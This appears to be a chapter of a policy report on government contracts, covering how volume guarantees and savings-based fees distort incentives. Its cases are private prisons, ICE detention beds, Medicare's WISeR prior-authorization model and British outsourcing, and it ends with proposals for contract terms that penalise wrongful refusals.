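A monthly invoice with a single total doesn't show repeat reviews or explain a rise in token use. To find repeat reviews, the buyer needs a record for each case, with an identifier that stays the same when the case comes back. To explain a rise in token use, it also needs the model version, the effort setting, and separate token counts for input, cached input, reasoning and visible output. Suppliers generally have most of this information already, and requiring it in the contract costs much less than asking for it during a dispute.

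## Avoiding guaranteed volumes

A volume guarantee is a buyer's promise to pay for a minimum quantity whether or not it uses that much. A department might agree to pay for at least 900,000 claim reviews a year, or for 5,000 chatbot licences. Suppliers often offer a lower price in return. The guarantee removes much of the supplier's risk, but it also changes how the buyer behaves, because use up to the minimum adds nothing to the bill.

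### Why suppliers ask for guarantees

A supplier that builds something for one customer has to recover the cost from that customer. A prison company pays to build a prison before the first prisoner arrives. An AI supplier may spend months connecting its model to a department's old records system and passing security checks, and it loses much of the money it spent on this if the department then sends half the expected work.

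Suppose a supplier expects to review 1,000,000 claims a year for three years at $5 each. It spends $6 million on setup, $1.8 million a year on staff and security, and 20 cents on each review. If the work arrives as expected, the supplier receives $15 million over the three years and spends $12 million. If the department's need falls by 30 percent after the first year, the supplier receives $12 million and makes almost no profit. A cautious supplier will therefore raise its price, ask for a guaranteed volume or decide not to bid.

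Now suppose the department guarantees 90 percent of the expected volume. In the second year it needs 700,000 reviews but pays for 900,000. Its need has fallen by 30 percent, but its bill has fallen by only 10 percent, from $5 million to $4.5 million. Without the guarantee it would have paid $3.5 million. It now pays $6.43 for each review it needs, instead of $5.

The department's managers can also order 200,000 more reviews at no extra charge. They might rerun claims the department has already approved, in case some are fraudulent. At $5 a claim, this would cost $1 million and might not be worth doing, but with no extra charge, almost any benefit seems to justify it. If the system wrongly flags 2 percent of those claims, though, 4,000 people will have to prove a second time that they are entitled to their money. Managers may also order extra checks to look diligent, because they worry that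 an auditor will see unused reviews as waste.

The supplier would spend $40,000 on these extra reviews and gain nothing from them. Below the guaranteed minimum, the pressure to do needless work comes from the buyer. Above the minimum, the supplier earns money on each extra unit, and the marginal-gain test applies as usual.

### Occupancy guarantees in private prisons

American private prison contracts often combine a daily fee for each prisoner with an occupancy guarantee. The daily fee gives the company a reason to hold people longer, while the guarantee gives the state a reason to fill the beds, though public debate tends to treat the two as one problem.

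*How Lockup Quotas and “Low-Crime Taxes” Guarantee Profits for Private Prison Corporations* (2013) reports occupancy guarantees in 41 of 62 state and local prison contracts, which it gives as 65 percent. The guarantees ranged from 80 to 100 percent of beds, most often 90 percent, and the appendix also lists an older California contract at 70 percent. The report was published by In the Public Interest, a group that campaigns to ban such guarantees. The group used whatever contracts it could obtain, so the sample is not random. Its count is still more reliable than its account of what the guarantees did, because the appendix cites the clause in most of the contracts and anyone with a copy of the contract can check it.

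Three of the group's cases show how a guarantee can affect a buyer. In 2012 Colorado agreed to keep at least 3,300 prisoners in three prisons run by Corrections Corporation of America, at $20,000 a prisoner for the year. The contracts for those prisons explicitly guaranteed no minimum, but the company had threatened to close one of the prisons and obtained the guarantee through the state budget. Colorado then sent prisoners to the company while its own prisons had empty beds, about 1,000 by March 2013. A local reform coalition estimated the cost at $2 million or more.

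Ohio guaranteed to pay for 665 prisoners at a 700-bed prison intended mainly for drunk drivers. When the courts did not convict enough drunk drivers, the state sent people who had committed robbery, assault and manslaughter, and the prison was not equipped to hold them.

In Arizona, an occupancy guarantee weakened the state's response to bad service. Three prisoners escaped from the Kingman prison in 2010, and two people were murdered afterwards. The state moved 238 high-risk prisoners out, refused to send new ones until the company running the prison had fixed the security faults, and stopped paying the 97 percent guarantee. The company claimed nearly $10 million for lost income. Arizona settled by resuming the guaranteed payments before the beds had filled, and paid more than $3 million for empty beds.

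In the Public Interest also argues that guarantees do not lower prices, noting that daily rates at three Arizona prisons rose by an average of 13.9 percent over the life of their contracts. This is weak evidence, because rates might have risen further without the guarantees, and Arizona got cheaper emergency beds in exchange for them.

### What Mississippi shows about the daily fee

The most careful study of time served under a daily fee is Mukherjee (2021), *Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism*. Mississippi's private prisons opened, expanded and closed at different times. State policy was to fill private beds first because they were cheaper, and officials filled each new prison within about two weeks. A prisoner's chance of going to a private prison therefore depended partly on whether beds happened to open during the sentence. Mukherjee used this timing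 to separate the effect of the prison from differences between prisoners, in a sample of 26,593 sentences that began between 1996 and 2004.

Prisoners who went to private prisons served about 90 extra days. In a separate estimate, they served an extra 4.8 percent of their sentences. A simple regression gave 85 days, and a comparison of closely matched pairs gave 71. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because a more standard version of the main method, in Mukherjee's online appendix, gives an implausible 672 fewer days. Mukherjee prefers a version designed for cases where each prisoner either goes to a private prison or does not.

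Conduct violations probably explain the delay. In private prisons, 46 percent of prisoners received at least one, compared with 18 percent in public prisons. After adjusting for differences between the prisoners, Mukherjee still found a gap of 9 to 14 percentage points. The state parole board considers violations when it decides whom to release. Companies may have issued more violations to keep beds full, but they also paid guards less, about $35,000 a year compared with $50,000 in public prisons. In *American capitalism and incarceration* (2021), an interview with the American Economic Association, Mukherjee attributed the extra violations to high staff turnover and inexperienced guards. If so, cutting labour costs unintentionally lengthened people's imprisonment, and the company lost nothing because it was paid by the day.

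State law required private prisons to cost at least 10 percent less per day than public ones. If the daily saving was 10 percent, stays that were 4.8 percent longer wiped out about half of what the state had hoped to save. Mukherjee found no clear change in reoffending, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

The study provides little evidence about the effects of guarantees. Two of Mississippi's four private prisons received a 90 percent guarantee in May 2001, but they were usually fuller than that, so the guarantee had no effect on payments. Prisoners served 91.5 extra days in those two prisons and 68.2 in the two without a guarantee. The gap nearly disappears when measured as a share of the sentence (6.1 against 5.4 percent), and Mukherjee concludes that the type of contract made no difference.

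A private prison might also affect how many people go to prison and for how long. In *Do Private Prisons Affect Criminal Sentencing?*, Dippel and Poyker (2023) compared courts on either side of state borders and found that sentences became slightly longer after a private prison opened. The whole effect came in the first two months, and opening a public prison had no effect. This does not fit the theory that companies influence judges directly. Dippel and Poyker think it is more likely that a new prison makes judges more aware of the available space. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that the effect faded once the prison was full.

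This is some evidence that spare capacity increases use even when nobody has promised to fill it. But neither study compares similar prisons with and without a binding guarantee, so we can't tell from them whether guarantees increase imprisonment. There is much stronger evidence that guarantees cost money when demand falls, mostly from immigration detention.

### Guaranteed beds in immigration detention

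US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) promises many detention operators payment for a fixed number of beds. According to GAO's *Immigration Detention* (2021), ICE spent $20.5 million in May 2020 on an average of more than 12,000 unused beds a day. The pandemic made that month unusual, but GAO also found that ICE had no strategy for deciding when to offer guarantees. For 28 of its 40 most recent contracts and agreements, ICE lacked required documents from its field offices, such as evidence that it needed the space. KPBS (2021) reported that some ICE field staff doubted whether the guarantees always served the government's interest.

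The advocacy groups DWN and CCR argue in *Banking on Detention* (2015) that paying for empty beds pressures ICE to fill them. That is plausible, but the 12,000 empty beds show that an agency can resist the pressure, at least during an emergency.

ICE told GAO in May 2024 that it would phase out guaranteed minimums. Instead, it planned to pay each operator's fixed costs based on expected use, with a right to reduce the payment if actual use was lower. By July 2025, ICE had not shown GAO any contract with such a right. Guaranteed payments continued into 2026, and GAO's November report, *Immigration Detention* (2026), lists them for April at five facilities ICE had recently acquired.

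A fixed price can have the same effect as a guarantee. GAO's *Immigration Detention* (June 2026) examines Camp East Montana, a tent facility in Texas that the Army bought on ICE's behalf under a contract worth up to $1.3 billion. The price depended on the camp's capacity rather than the number of people held there. The Army paid up to $11.5 million for guards, meals and other services in the first half of August 2025, before any detainees had arrived. In late February 2026, ICE was paying for meals for 5,000 people while the camp held about 1,600. Between October and mid-March, ICE spent about $7.1 million on unneeded meals, not counting a 10 percent margin that GAO allowed for sudden arrivals. ICE ended the contract in April, but when GAO published its report, the new contract still lacked tiered prices and ICE was still paying for unneeded meals.

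### Minimum commitments in AI contracts

Volume guarantees in AI contracts are usually called something else. Under a committed-spend agreement, the buyer promises to spend a certain sum over a year or more in return for a discount. Licence contracts may set a minimum number of seats. A buyer can also reserve computing capacity and pay for it by the hour whether or not it is used, or prepay for credits that expire at the end of the year.

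Expiring credits encourage a rush of low-value work in the last few weeks. A commitment in dollars can also become too large even if the buyer's need stays the same. A department that expects to use $5 million worth of tokens a year might commit to spending $4.5 million. If the price per token then halves, the same work costs $2.5 million, and the department must find $2 million of extra work or pay for tokens it doesn't use. Committing to a number of tokens at a fixed price removes the need for extra work, but the department keeps paying the old price.

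Reserved capacity can be good value for a service that has to respond quickly at busy times. Suppose it costs $30 an hour, and the same work would cost $50 an hour on demand. Reserving is cheaper if the department uses the capacity more than 60 percent of the time. A help desk open 45 hours a week would use it only 27 percent of the time, so the department would save money only if it found enough other work for nights and weekends. Clearing a real backlog would be a good use of those hours, but searching old files for something to flag probably would not.

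Departments sometimes add to the pressure with their own targets for staff use. If managers must show that 80 percent of staff use a chatbot every week, staff can meet the target by asking it questions they could have answered themselves. High use does not measure how much time the tool saves or whether the work improves. A department that has bought too many seats has an extra reason to set such a target, because high use makes the purchase look justified.

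AI suppliers also have a weaker case for guaranteed volumes than prison companies, because they can usually sell spare computing capacity to someone else, while few buyers other than governments want prison cells. The case is stronger for work with no other customer, such as adapting a system to one department's records or running a model on an isolated computer system for classified data.

Published contract data suggest that large guarantees are uncommon in US federal AI contracts, at least at signing. Many of these contracts set a high ceiling and a small minimum, and under federal rules the minimum should not exceed what the agency is fairly certain to order. The agency must also commit the money for a guaranteed minimum when it signs. In the contracts that Denford and colleagues counted, commitments came to about 8 percent of the potential value, so guaranteed minimums cannot have totaled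 more than that. The Defense Department's June 2025 agreement with OpenAI had a $200 million ceiling, and the department announced an initial commitment of just under $2 million. Later orders may still include minimum seats or expiring credits, which these totals do not show.

### Drafting a safer commitment

The supplier's best argument for a guarantee is that it must recover its set-up costs, but the buyer can pay those openly instead. The table uses the earlier three-year example, in which need falls by 30 percent after the first year. All four contracts would cost $15 million if need had stayed as expected.

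| Terms | Three-year bill after the fall | Charge for one more review | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 a review, no guarantee | $12.0 million | $5 | $0.12 million |
| $5 a review, 90 percent guarantee | $14.0 million | $0 | $2.12 million |
| $5 a review, minimum falling from 90 to 60 to 30 percent | $12.0 million | $5 | $0.12 million |
| $6 million for set-up, then $3 a review | $13.2 million | $3 | $1.32 million |

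If the department pays for set-up, the two sides share the loss, and the department still has a reason not to order needless reviews. It should pay in stages, as the supplier completes and tests each part of the system, and running charges should start only when real cases arrive. The Army's charges started earlier, and it paid for an empty camp. The supplier still earns a good margin on each review at $3, so the contract still needs a strict definition of a case.

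A falling minimum suits a supplier worried about a collapse in demand. In the example it doesn't change the bill, but it would protect the supplier if need fell by more than 40 percent in the second year. The minimum should shrink as the supplier recovers its investment and end once it has done so.

A supplier should charge less in return for a guarantee, and the buyer can work out whether the discount is large enough. If the department sees a one-in-four chance of the 30 percent fall, the guarantee adds an average of $500,000 to the three-year bill. The department would need a discount of about 3.4 percent to break even, before counting any harm from needless reviews. It should record this calculation and the evidence for its forecast before it signs.

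For services whose running costs change with demand, GAO recommends tiered prices, so that the bill falls when use drops into a lower band.

Rollover lets the buyer carry unused volume into the next year, so it has no reason to rush to use it up at year-end. Rollover does not help if need has fallen permanently, so the buyer should also be allowed to transfer or resell unused volume to other public bodies. One minimum shared by several agencies is safer than a separate minimum for each, because demand may rise in one while it falls in another. TRAC (2025), a research group that publishes federal data, found that ICE was using 76 percent of its contracted detention beds nationally in April 2025, yet 45 of 181 facilities held more people than their contracts covered.

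The contract should also set a yearly cap on volume, close to the forecast, that officials can raise only by giving written reasons. This limits both the supplier's bill and the department's temptation to invent work. If need falls, the department should lower the cap, even if it has already paid for more.

The minimum should stop applying whenever the buyer suspends the service because of poor quality, safety concerns or a change in the law. Arizona's settlement over Kingman shows what can happen otherwise. A department that finds serious errors in an AI system may hesitate to switch it off if it must pay the same amount either way.

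A guaranteed minimum should never count refusals, fraud flags, investigations or other decisions against people. If a department guarantees payment for 50,000 fraud flags and the system finds only 35,000 suspicious claims, staff can lower the threshold to get the other 15,000, and most of those will fall on honest claimants. Counting a neutral unit such as applications is safer, but it can still lead to needless checks on people, as the 200,000 repeat reviews in the earlier example show. The contract should therefore pay only for reviews of new applications and of existing cases in which an official has recorded a specific reason to look again.

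## Paying for results or savings without rewarding wrongful refusals

Much of the advice to governments on buying AI is to pay for outcomes. Vought's memorandum encourages US agencies to write performance-based requirements, and the Open Contracting Partnership wants payment to depend partly on results once a system is in use. Under payment by results, the supplier's income depends on a measured outcome rather than the amount of work, so the supplier gains nothing from extra tokens, repeat reviews or slow programmers.

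Paying for results also lets a buyer without technical staff specify only what the system should achieve and leave the method to the supplier. It gives a supplier that knows its model is poor a reason not to bid, which reduces adverse selection. If the project fails, the supplier bears much of the loss, although it will charge for taking that risk.

These advantages depend on an outcome that the buyer wants and can measure, and that the supplier can't reach by harming someone. Software that predicts lift breakdowns in public buildings meets these conditions fairly well, because the hours that lifts spend out of service are easy to record. A system that reviews claims doesn't, because the buyer wants correct decisions, and somebody has to review a case again to check whether the decision was correct. Savings are much easier to measure, so contract writers are tempted to pay for them, even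 though refusing a valid claim saves just as much as refusing an invalid one.

### How WISeR pays for savings

Medicare, the US federal health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, has traditionally paid for most treatments without requiring approval in advance. On 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began testing a different approach in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, one technology company in each state uses AI to help review 13 kinds of treatment, including spinal steroid injections, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS plans to run the test until the end of 2031.

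A doctor can ask the WISeR company for approval before treatment, or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that in both cases the regional contractors that process Medicare claims must follow the company's decision. CMS pays those contractors for the cost of their own reviews, so they have no stake in the result, but it pays the WISeR companies a share of the spending they avert.

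When CMS invited applications in 2025, it promised a percentage of the savings without giving a figure, and some press reports have put the share between 10 and 20 percent. The figure in CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide* is 25 percent, for every treatment and every state. For each refused request, CMS calculates:

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is the average amount Medicare paid in that state over the previous 12 months when a patient had the treatment, including most other services billed for the same day. The discount is the share of claims for the treatment that the regional contractors already refused as medically unnecessary in 2025, since the company did not cause those savings. The quality multiplier is 100 percent for a company that earns at least 85 percent of the available quality points, 95 percent for one that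 earns 60 to 84 percent, and 90 percent for any lower score.

With a benchmark of $2,000 and a discount of 3 percent, the company earns $485 for a refusal at the top quality score, $436.50 for one at the bottom score, and nothing for an approval. If the doctor treats the patient first, CMS applies the same percentages to the actual bill.

A company receives at most one payment for the same patient, treatment and provider within 120 days, however often the provider resubmits the request. It receives nothing if a resubmission succeeds within that time, and CMS takes the payment back if the provider or patient later wins an appeal. CMS settles the account at least 120 days after each quarter ends, but it may advance half of the projected payment before it knows the quality score or the result of every resubmission.

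Two details in the guide weaken these limits. After 120 days, a repeat request counts as a new one, so a company can earn a second payment for refusing the same patient the same treatment. A company may also refuse a request with incomplete paperwork. If the clinic never fixes the paperwork, the company can earn as much as it would for refusing a useless operation.

### CMS's defence

Mehmet Oz, who leads CMS, said in December 2025 that "the purpose of these is not to deny care", as KFF Health News reported in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. CMS wants to stop treatments that do not help patients and may hurt them. It has some reason to look for waste, since the health department's inspector general found that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700 percent in two years.

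CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets out the safeguards. The companies must apply Medicare's existing coverage rules. Software alone can approve a request, but a licensed clinician must review every refusal. Providers can resubmit as often as they like, and each time they can ask to discuss the case with a clinician. CMS audits decisions and cuts the companies' payments for inaccurate or late ones. It can also demand a corrective plan, withhold payment or remove a company from the programme for poor performance.

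CMS also argues that the single payment rewards accuracy. The company pays for every review itself, including repeat reviews, so a careless refusal costs it money if the request is resubmitted. Patients and providers keep all their rights of appeal, and the company loses its payment if an appeal succeeds.

Other safeguards limit which patients face a review. CMS says it looked for non-urgent treatments, and in April 2026 it delayed reviews of two planned treatments, including deep brain stimulation, to allow more time to prepare, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Providers can earn an exemption of at least a year if they submit at least ten requests and the company approves 90 percent of them. The first exemptions were due in July.

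The rule on clinicians is probably the most useful safeguard, because it makes refusing slower and more expensive than approving. The conflict of interest remains, however, because the clinicians work for the company that earns the fee.

### What a wrongful refusal earns

Whether the clawback deters wrongful refusals is a matter of arithmetic. Let *B* be the value of the treatment and *s* the supplier's share. Let *r* be the probability that somebody reverses a wrongful refusal, and *P* an extra penalty for each reversal. If the refusal stands, the supplier keeps *sB*. If somebody reverses it, the supplier hands back *sB* and pays *P*. On average, before handling costs, a wrongful refusal earns:

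gain = sB(1 − r) − rP

With a clawback alone, *P* is zero and the gain is *sB*(1 − *r*). That is positive unless somebody catches every single wrongful refusal. The supplier returns what it earned from the refusals that fail and keeps the rest, like a shoplifter whose only punishment is to give back whatever the guard finds. To make wrongful refusals unprofitable, the contract needs:

P > sB(1 − r) / r

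If a supplier keeps 15 percent of the savings from refusing a $2,000 treatment, it earns $300 for each refusal that stands. With a 10 percent chance of reversal, it earns an average of $270 per refusal. The penalty for a reversed refusal, *P*, applies to only one refusal in ten, so it must exceed $2,700 to outweigh those earnings. At WISeR's 25 percent share, leaving out the discount and the quality multiplier, *P* must exceed $4,500.

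| Chance of reversal | Minimum penalty at a 15 percent share | Minimum penalty at a 25 percent share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | $300 | $500 |
| 25 percent | $900 | $1,500 |
| 10 percent | $2,700 | $4,500 |
| 5 percent | $5,700 | $9,500 |
| 1 percent | $29,700 | $49,500 |

The cost of handling refusals slightly reduces the penalty needed. If a clinician who costs $150 an hour spends 20 minutes on each refusal, the gain from refusing falls by $50 and the penalty needed falls from $4,500 to $4,000. More expensive treatments need proportionally larger penalties.

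WISeR has no fixed penalty for each reversal. Its routine penalty is the quality multiplier, which is too small to deter wrongful refusals. Suppose a company's justified refusals would earn $10 million in a quarter at the top quality score. If wrongful refusals raise that to $12 million but drop the company's score to the lowest band, its payment is cut by 10 percent and it still receives $10.8 million. Any increase of more than about 11 percent in refusals that stand leaves the company better off, even at the lowest score. Once the score is in the lowest band, further errors don't reduce the multiplier.

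The threat of removal from the programme is much stronger, especially for a company that wants other government work. CMS could probably find a replacement, because records released to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, show that 66 companies applied. But CMS would first have to detect the errors, and a new company would need time to connect its systems.

As with needless repeat reviews, none of this has to be deliberate. Managers decide how many documents the software demands, and they will see income rise and fall with that number.

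### Who bears the cost of appealing

The value of *r* depends on whether someone thinks a refusal is worth challenging. In WISeR, free resubmission should raise *r*. A formal appeal is harder, because nobody can appeal the refusal of a request. The clinic has to treat the patient anyway, bill Medicare, wait for the denial and appeal that. If the patient gives up on the treatment, there is no bill to appeal over, and the company keeps its payment.

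The clinic may also have little reason to contest a refusal. It might make a $300 profit on a $2,000 treatment. If each resubmission takes $200 of staff time and has an even chance of success, the clinic loses money on average by trying. The patient has more at stake, but usually depends on the clinic for the medical records. Patients also lose time. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer who had to make two round trips, totaling ten hours on the road, for a back injection that used to take one trip.

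Private Medicare plans have required advance approval for years, and the health department's inspector general has studied their refusals. The inspector general found that the plans overturned 75 percent of the refusals that people appealed, a finding that 31 House Democrats cited in a letter to CMS, according to Becker's article *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*. Patients and providers appealed only about 1 percent of refusals, so the 75 percent figure is not *r*, and the plans reversed fewer than one refusal in a hundred.

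The chance must have been higher for wrongful refusals alone, since many of the other refusals were presumably correct. In a later sample, the inspector general found that 13 percent of refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. If the same percentage applied in the earlier years, and every successful appeal corrected a wrongful refusal, *r* was about 6 percent. At WISeR's share and a value of $2,000, the penalty would have to exceed about $8,200. This is only a rough guide to WISeR, where resubmission is easier and the appeals process is different.

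A buyer can raise *r* at little expense. It can require the supplier to give a specific reason for each refusal and name any missing document, and it can let people challenge a decision by phone, free of charge and without a short deadline. When a reversal reveals a recurring fault, such as a model that misreads handwritten notes, the supplier should have to find and correct every similar refusal at its own expense. The buyer can also review a random sample of refusals to catch errors that nobody has appealed.

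### WISeR's first year

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the programme and has published many of them. According to EFF, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests between them in the first three months, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. The records released in October include warning letters from CMS to four of the six companies. Hanson summarises these letters and the companies' replies in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*.

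| Company and state | Published decision rates | CMS's letter (2026) | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtix, Washington | Refused more than it approved in the first three months | 17 March: blank or incomplete decision letters and questionable patterns of refusal | No written reply released |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Approves about 80 percent | 20 February: portal still not working after an extension; payments at risk | No written reply released |
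| Genzeon, New Jersey | None | 6 February: 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | None | 27 February: no decision letters sent | Blamed a late start and technical faults; said clinical review was unaffected |
| Cohere, Texas | Approved 62 percent at first | None released | Referred questions to CMS |
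| Humata, Oklahoma | None | None released | Said CMS was better placed to give refusal rates |

The Texas rate comes from National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026). The Ohio rate comes from Innovaccer's own slides, in the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Model* (2026). The slides also show that the company dismissed about 22 percent of its 45,000 cases since May without a medical review, for example because the treatment was outside the programme. The 80 percent presumably refers only to the cases it decided. Cohere and Humata gave their responses to Think Global Health for *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*.

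Accounts differ on which company CMS told to submit a corrective action plan. EFF named Virtix, but Hanson's account of the letters mentions such a demand only to Innovaccer.

The published figures only count decisions, so refusal rates do not show how many refusals were wrong. CMS chose these treatments because it suspected waste, so an honest reviewer might refuse many requests. Clinics were also new to the process and probably left out documents that they later learned to include. A company with a low refusal rate could still be refusing the wrong patients. To measure wrongful refusals, CMS would need qualified reviewers to examine a random sample of cases without knowing the original decisions.

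The fee is also not a good explanation for everything that went wrong. All six companies earn the same 25 percent, yet their published approval rates range from below half to about 80 percent. CMS pays only for refusals, so a company earns nothing from a late answer, and the backlogs look more like the result of a rushed launch and too few staff. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that the company would approve every request automatically until the software was ready, which meant giving up any payment for refusals.

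The delays were serious for patients, whatever caused them. Doctors in Ohio told CMS that patients were crying in pain while they waited. In Washington, a hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals for *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, published by Senator Cantwell's office, and found that patients who used to get treatment within about two weeks were waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone. Hospitals earn money from these treatments and dislike the extra paperwork, so they are not neutral, but CMS's letters confirm that several companies missed their deadlines. In Arizona, some doctors who had obtained approval were refused payment because a tracking number had not arrived in time, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.

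### The votes in Congress

On 12 May 2026 GAO decided that the notice announcing WISeR was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance and that the programme did not change what Medicare covers. GAO replied that the notice had companies decide claims under a new review process and a different form of payment, which could change the outcomes. It did not find that the companies had refused valid claims, and it said the programme's effects on coverage were still unclear.

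The decision helped opponents seek repeal under a special procedure. In July the Senate voted 46 to 50 along party lines against taking up a repeal resolution from Senator Ron Wyden (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). But in June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a bill that would bar federal money for WISeR and similar programmes. According to Hanson, that bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap spending law that left the programme running.

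WISeR was therefore still operating in early December 2026. The stopgap expires on 11 December, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January, so the programme could end well before 2031. It could also grow, since a June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. Wrongly refusing those services would do more harm and would often earn the company more, because its payment rises with the price of the treatment.

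### Concentrix and British tax credits

A contract of this kind has already collapsed in Britain. In 2014 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, hired the American outsourcing company Concentrix to look for error and fraud in tax credits, which topped up the incomes of low-paid workers and families with children. HMRC paid Concentrix a share of the savings from correcting awards, and could reduce the payment for poor performance.

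Concentrix used data to pick out suspicious claims, such as those of single parents who might have an undeclared partner. It then asked the claimants for evidence by letter. If they did not reply in time, or the company did not process the reply, their payments could stop. MPs heard of one claimant who had to disprove a relationship with RS McColl, a chain of newsagents. In the summer of 2016 the company could not handle the number of calls, and many families went without money for weeks. HMRC took back 181,000 unfinished cases that autumn and ended the contract early.

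The National Audit Office, which audits British central government, investigated in 2017 and found that the contract had saved about £193 million, when HMRC had expected £1.03 billion. HMRC overturned about 87 percent of the decisions it reconsidered after claimants challenged them in 2016. People with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review, and some won only because they sent new evidence, so the error rate among all decisions must have been lower. Even so, the process took money from many people who were entitled to it.

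Understaffing at Concentrix also contributed to the problem, and any contractor paid by results has a reason to save on staff whose work doesn't add to the result. Answering claimants' calls could only reduce the savings that Concentrix was paid for. A deduction for unanswered calls therefore has to exceed the wages a contractor saves plus the fees it would risk by answering.

### Medicare's recovery auditors

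Before WISeR, CMS already paid contingency fees to recovery auditors, who look for mistakes in claims that Medicare has paid and keep a percentage of the money they recover. GAO points out that WISeR's companies instead review claims before payment. The timing makes a large difference to *r*. By the time a recovery auditor objects, the patient has had the treatment and the hospital has the money, so the hospital stands to lose the whole sum and not just its profit. Hospitals also have lawyers and billing staff who can contest the auditor's decision.

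Hospitals appealed in large numbers. Auditors had to return their fee when a hospital won, but with fees of roughly 9 to 12.5 percent on most claims, they still gained by challenging doubtful cases. By the mid-2010s, more than 800,000 Medicare appeals of all kinds were waiting for a judge, and the auditors' work had contributed heavily to the backlog. In 2014 CMS offered to settle many of the hospital cases by paying 68 percent of their value. It later made auditors wait for their fee until the second stage of appeal was over, and required them to keep the share of their decisions overturned on appeal below a set limit.

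The auditors also earn a fee for finding underpayments, an early attempt to reward accuracy in both directions. In fiscal 2013 they identified about $3.65 billion in overpayments and $102 million in underpayments. Hospitals rarely bill too little, so much of this gap probably reflects a real difference in errors. But auditors who earn the same percentage for both kinds of error will put more effort into the kind that is larger or easier to find. A contract that relies on such a fee to protect claimants should pay more for finding a wrongful refusal than a wrongful payment.

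### Easy cases in the Work Programme

Payment by results can also fail when the outcome being paid for is plainly good. Under the Work Programme, which began in 2011, the British government paid providers mainly for getting unemployed people into work and keeping them there. The government expected providers to neglect people with poor prospects, so it offered much higher fees for some groups, up to about £13,700 for a person who had long been on sickness benefits.

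This was not enough. Researchers who evaluated the programme for the government found that providers gave more help to people who were nearly ready for work. The National Audit Office reported in 2014 that providers planned to spend 54 percent less on each person in the harder-to-help groups than they had promised in their bids.

A provider earns the fee only if the person finds work, so extra help is worth the fee multiplied by the increase in that person's chances. Suppose intensive help costs £1,000. If it raises a sick person's chance of a lasting job from 5 to 10 percent, it is worth £685 to the provider even at the highest fee, which is less than it costs. If it raises the chance from 30 to 60 percent for someone with a £4,000 fee, it is worth £1,200. Raising the fee for a whole group doesn't solve this, because each group contains easier and harder cases, and the provider can tell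 them apart better than the government can.

AI makes it easier for suppliers to sort people by how likely they are to succeed. A supplier that runs an AI job coach could predict on the first day who is likely to find work and give everyone else a basic chatbot. The contract should therefore set a minimum level of help for every person. The buyer should also compare results with those of similar people who did not use the service, so that it does not pay for people who would have found work anyway.

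### Drafting a safer payment

For a system that decides claims, the safest starting point is a flat fee for each decision, the same for approvals and refusals, with deductions for errors of both kinds. The buyer estimates the number of errors by having independent reviewers check a random sample, and applies the result to all decisions:

payment = fee × decisions − a × wrongful refusals − b × wrongful approvals

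Suppose the supplier makes 100,000 decisions at $40 each, with a deduction of $500 for each wrongful refusal and $250 for each wrongful approval. If the sample suggests there were 1,000 wrongful refusals and 2,000 wrongful approvals, the bill falls from $4 million to $3 million. Because the estimate covers every decision, an additional wrongful refusal costs the supplier $500 on average whether or not the patient appeals. The buyer no longer has to rely on appeals by sick or poor people to enforce its contract.

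The deductions for wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals should each reflect the harm that the error does. The supplier will approve doubtful claims if only wrongful refusals reduce its pay, and refuse them if only wrongful approvals do. Reviewers must therefore check approvals as thoroughly as refusals, and their pay must not depend on what they find. Each deduction must also exceed what the supplier saves through careless work, as with the quality bonus in the earlier example.

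Some agencies will still want to pay a share of savings, often because they have no budget for the work and the savings would cover the fee. But the fees may far exceed the cost of the reviews. If a company refuses a quarter of the requests it receives and earns $485 for each refusal that stands, the agency pays an average of up to $121 per request. An agency should also ask for a flat-fee bid so that it can compare the costs.

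If the contract keeps paying the supplier a share of savings, the share should be small. At 2 percent of a $2,000 treatment, the supplier earns $40 from a refusal, and with a 10 percent chance of reversal, a penalty of just over $360 removes the expected gain. At 25 percent, the penalty would have to exceed $4,500, which suppliers would resist. A yearly cap on the total fee also helps, because the supplier earns nothing from further refusals once it reaches the cap. The buyer should base the cap on its own estimate of how many claims are invalid, not on the supplier's forecast of savings.

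The contract should delay payment until the time for appeals has passed, with no advances on refusals that can still be overturned. The delay makes the money easier to recover and catches late reversals, but without an extra penalty, the contractor still profits from every wrongful refusal that isn't overturned by then. When a refusal is overturned, the penalty should go first to the patient or claimant, and then to the clinic or adviser who spent time on the challenge. That gives people a reason to appeal, which raises *r*.

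## Setting quality standards for systems that assess people

Before a buyer can deduct money for errors, it has to define an error and have a reliable way to count them. Both are difficult when the service involves judging a person, such as how far someone can walk without pain. Britain has paid companies to help make such judgements for two decades. Health professionals do the work rather than AI, but officials face the same problem of checking the quality of a very large number of assessments they did not see.

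### How Britain pays for disability assessments

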